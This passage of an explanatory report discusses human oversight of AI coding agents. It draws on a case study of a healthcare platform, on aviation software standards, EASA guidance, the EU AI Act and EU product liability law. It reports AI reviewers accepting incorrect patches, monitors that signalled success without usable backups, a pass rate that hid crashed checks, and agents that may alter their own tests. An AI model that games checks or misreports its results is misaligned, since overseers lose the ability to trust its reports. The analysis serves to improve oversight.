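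The comparison with buildings is therefore weaker than it looks. The director relies on an engineer who has checked the calculations and can lose a licence over a mistake. An AI reviewer has no licence, and the best one in Shen and colleagues' tests accepted 45% of the incorrect patches.

### A platform whose operator couldn't read the code

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes an operator in nearly the director's position. She was in charge of a platform, built by coding agents, that a healthcare practice uses for scheduling, payroll and help with note-taking. She had no formal training in software engineering and could not have written the platform herself. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her in June and August 2026 and compared her account with six months of project records.

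For each feature, the operator described what she wanted, then approved or revised the agent's proposed approach. The agent then wrote the code, which had to pass the project's tests. A separately started agent, which had not seen the first one's conversation, reviewed the change. The change then went to staging, a private copy of the platform where the operator could try it, and went live only if she approved. File permissions and the platform's architecture prevented the agents from accessing the live system's data.

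For difficult decisions, she could ask models from several companies the same question, and each answered without seeing the others' replies. The everyday reviewers, however, were Claude models like the agent that wrote the code, so they may have shared some of its blind spots. Agents could also propose lessons for later sessions, and she decided which to keep.

She had therefore delegated the writing and much of the technical review, but she still decided what went live and what future agents would be told. She had good evidence when she could see the result. For example, she could reject a faulty scheduling page in staging without knowing anything about its code. But she couldn't see whether a backup would work or whether an audit had finished, so she depended on reports from other software for those.

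"I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers, and the project recreated failures to confirm that its tests caught them. Ferris and Bonilla also compared the project's checks with 84 items from three public lists of security weaknesses and the US health-privacy rules. The checks covered 69 items (82%), which is respectable for someone without training but leaves 15 gaps. Even where a check covers an item, it may not work.

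### Checks that reported success

The platform had several backup monitors, which checked that intermediate steps had happened but not that a usable backup existed. A backup job can start on time, finish, and leave behind a file that nobody can restore. To find out whether a backup is usable, someone has to restore it on a spare machine and open some of the records.

One audit stopped running without producing an error. Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so the total left out missing checks. If 80 of 100 checks pass, for example, the pass rate is 80%. If 15 of the failing checks then crash and return nothing, the rate rises to 80 out of 85, or 94%, which makes the platform appear healthier.

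The most damaging incident involved a monitor that could act on its own classifications. It misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform. A monitor that runs every ten minutes and raises a false alarm 1% of the time will raise about 1.4 false alarms a day. Each one wastes a few minutes of somebody's time if the monitor can only send a message, but may destroy hours of work if it can restart jobs.

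Ferris and Bonilla relate these incidents to the oracle problem, since in each case a reassuring signal supported a stronger claim than the evidence justified. They draw four questions from them:

1. Does the check observe the outcome that people care about, or only something that usually goes with it?
2. Is there evidence that the check ran?
3. Do missing or empty results stay visible?
4. Is the check's authority limited enough that a wrong result can't immediately set off a harmful action?

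The clinics' director could ask all four about the merged records without reading any code. A message that the merge has finished is only a proxy for what she cares about. Comparing each patient's allergies before and after the merge comes much closer, as long as her report still lists the comparison on days when no result arrives. If allergies are missing, the check should stop the release and alert someone rather than rewrite the records.

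The case covers one operator and one platform. The operator helped create both the platform and its method of supervision, so she may have seen them too favourably. Ferris and Bonilla did not show that her workflow reduced defects, or that the platform was secure or met its legal obligations. The project records also include only the failures that somebody eventually noticed. The case is therefore much better evidence of how this kind of control can fail than of how well it works.

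### From reading code to improving context

In Boris Cherny's steps of automation, professional programmers similarly shift from reading code to asking what the model didn't know and giving it that information for next time. To move up a step, a team has to give the model ways to check its own work from end to end.

According to InfoQ's *Inside the Development Workflow of Claude Code's Creator* (2026), Cherny runs five sessions of Claude Code on his laptop and another five to ten on Anthropic's website, which leaves him little time for reading.

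After FORTRAN arrived in 1957, compilers translated programs into machine instructions, and programmers gave up reading those instructions as checking every one by hand became less practical. Engineers turned first to proofs that a compiler was correct, and later to standard test suites and other automatic checks. Ferris and Bonilla consider this a useful but limited precedent, because a compiler translates a program that somebody has already written, while a coding agent has to guess what the user left out and may alter its own tests.

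The operator's platform is a demanding test of Cherny's steps because she supervised it without relying on line-by-line code review. She kept a rulebook that the main coding agent reread at the start of each session. When someone confirmed a failure, the agent fixed it, looked for similar problems elsewhere and recorded any lesson worth keeping. This is very close to what Cherny recommends.

But better context can prevent a mistake from recurring only after somebody notices it. While the backup monitors reported success, nobody had a reason to ask what the agent that built them didn't know. Cherny's condition for advancing would have helped, since an end-to-end check of a backup must include restoring it. The operator met that condition for the pages she could try in staging but not for the backups. So it may make more sense to assign a step to each part of a system than to a person or company.

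Cherny can also read the code when a result looks wrong, which the operator couldn't usefully do. His employer, Anthropic, still has people take part in some reviews. Its *Running an AI-native engineering org* recommends lawyers for questions of legal risk, and specialists for security-sensitive code and for boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts of a system. By that standard, the operator needed a human specialist for access control, but the workflow Ferris and Bonilla describe doesn't include one.

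### Traceability in aviation software

Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* argues that traditional controls on software development assume people perform every step, and that these controls stop working once agents write code quickly. Anthropic sells such an agent, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Aviation has some of the strictest traditional controls, and they show what a team gives up by starting without requirements.

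Makers of aircraft software usually follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard that regulators accept as a way to show that software is fit to fly. It has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure would not affect safety. Levels closer to A require more evidence.

Much of this evidence is requirements traceability, in which engineers link each requirement for the aircraft system to more detailed software requirements, and link those to code and tests. The links show whether every requirement has code that implements it and tests that check it, and why each part of the code exists. For more critical software, engineers also measure which code the tests ran, because code that no test reached may not implement any requirement.

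The clinic's booking page would fail this exercise because the box for medical details traces back to no requirement. DO-178C also has a procedure for choices like the 30-minute appointments. Programmers of aircraft software fill gaps with their own judgement too, but when a design choice goes beyond the higher-level requirements, they must record it as a "derived requirement" and pass it to the people assessing the system's safety.

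An agent could read the booking page's finished code, write requirements from it, and link every line to a requirement within minutes. Those requirements would be worthless as evidence of what the clinic wanted. The agent would include a requirement that the page ask for the reason for a visit because the page already does, even though nobody had decided whether the clinic wanted that question.

Agents can still write code for safety-critical systems if people agree the requirements first. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) set out a related principle for AI tools in a paper to aviation authorities. A tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but it needs qualification to a level that matches the risk if people rely on its output in safety-related work without that verification.

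### Learned systems in aircraft

Traceability is harder for a trained network, even when its developers start with requirements. Suppose a network has to find the runway in a camera image. Engineers can specify how often it must succeed and in what weather, but they can't link a requirement about fog to particular weights, because the same weights also affect its results on a clear day. EASA acknowledges that it may be difficult to fully describe learned behaviour by breaking requirements into smaller ones, as engineers do for conventional systems.

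EASA proposes to gather evidence about how developers built a neural network and how it performs. Developers would state the conditions in which the system is meant to work and show that they collected, selected and labelled suitable data for them. They would then test whether the network still works on new and disturbed inputs, and monitor it once it is in use. EASA's guidance has separate steps for verifying the training process, the data and the model used in operation.

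For the runway network, a regulator could ask how many training images show fog, and whether the test images come from airports absent from the training data. The answers would not explain any single output, and they would be less useful if the list of conditions omitted one that affects the results. Camera type was such a condition for D'Amour and colleagues' eye-disease networks, whose results varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera.

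These rules are still proposals. EASA published its draft specifications in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act, and AIN (2025) reported that the public had three months to comment. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released broader draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning and to operations where no human user may be present. Comments on the broader guidance closed on 12 August.

For systems that do have a human user, EASA warns in its paper to the authorities that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. The person also needs training, clear responsibility, and a workable way to override the system and recover from its mistakes.

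### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets similar conditions for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's current text, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much.

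The article requires both authority and evidence, in the senses used earlier. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, it also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The law can waive this confirmation requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Little of this would help the clinics, because Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, not ordinary software that an AI system wrote, such as the booking page. The no-show predictor is an AI system, but it probably isn't high-risk unless its use is listed in the Act. The other route to high-risk status is mainly for safety components of products, and under the latest amendments, functions that serve only efficiency or convenience are not safety functions.

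Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as remote identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

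Aircraft are a separate case. When the Commission makes aviation rules, it has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account, and EASA's draft specifications are meant to do this.

### Who pays when software does harm

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, deals with who compensates a patient when oversight fails, which Article 14 doesn't settle. It expressly includes software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (an official correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December). Member states must implement it in national law.

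Suppose the clinics' software deletes the record of a patient's penicillin allergy, a doctor prescribes penicillin and the patient has a severe reaction. The patient would have to prove that the software was defective, that they suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone had been careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so the software could do everything the clinics asked for and still be defective. If a product can keep learning or acquire new features after release, the court must also consider the effect of that ability.

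The patient's claim over the reaction would probably be against the group of clinics, because the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. The group would pay, even though the director made the decision. No contract could limit the group's liability to the patient. If the fault came from a later update under the group's control, the group couldn't escape liability by showing that the first version was sound.

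The company behind the coding agent is also a manufacturer, at least of the agent. It is less clear whether the company is liable for code the agent writes for a customer. The directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product, but its definitions don't mention AI-generated code. Courts will have to decide who manufactured such code.

The directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used purely for professional purposes, and loss of data not used professionally. A patient who loses a morning to a double booking would get no compensation under it, and a leak of medical details is mainly a matter for data protection law.

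The directive makes good records valuable. If a patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the group to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume that the software was defective if the group does not. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, the court must presume the defect if the patient shows that it is likely. To rebut either presumption, the group would need to show what it tested and what the results were, and a pass rate that leaves out missing checks would not help much.

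A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence might protect a company whose trained model has a dangerous ability that no known test could have revealed. It would not protect the clinics, whose staff could have found the missing allergy by merging two test records. The defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, so it makes no difference that the director can't read code.
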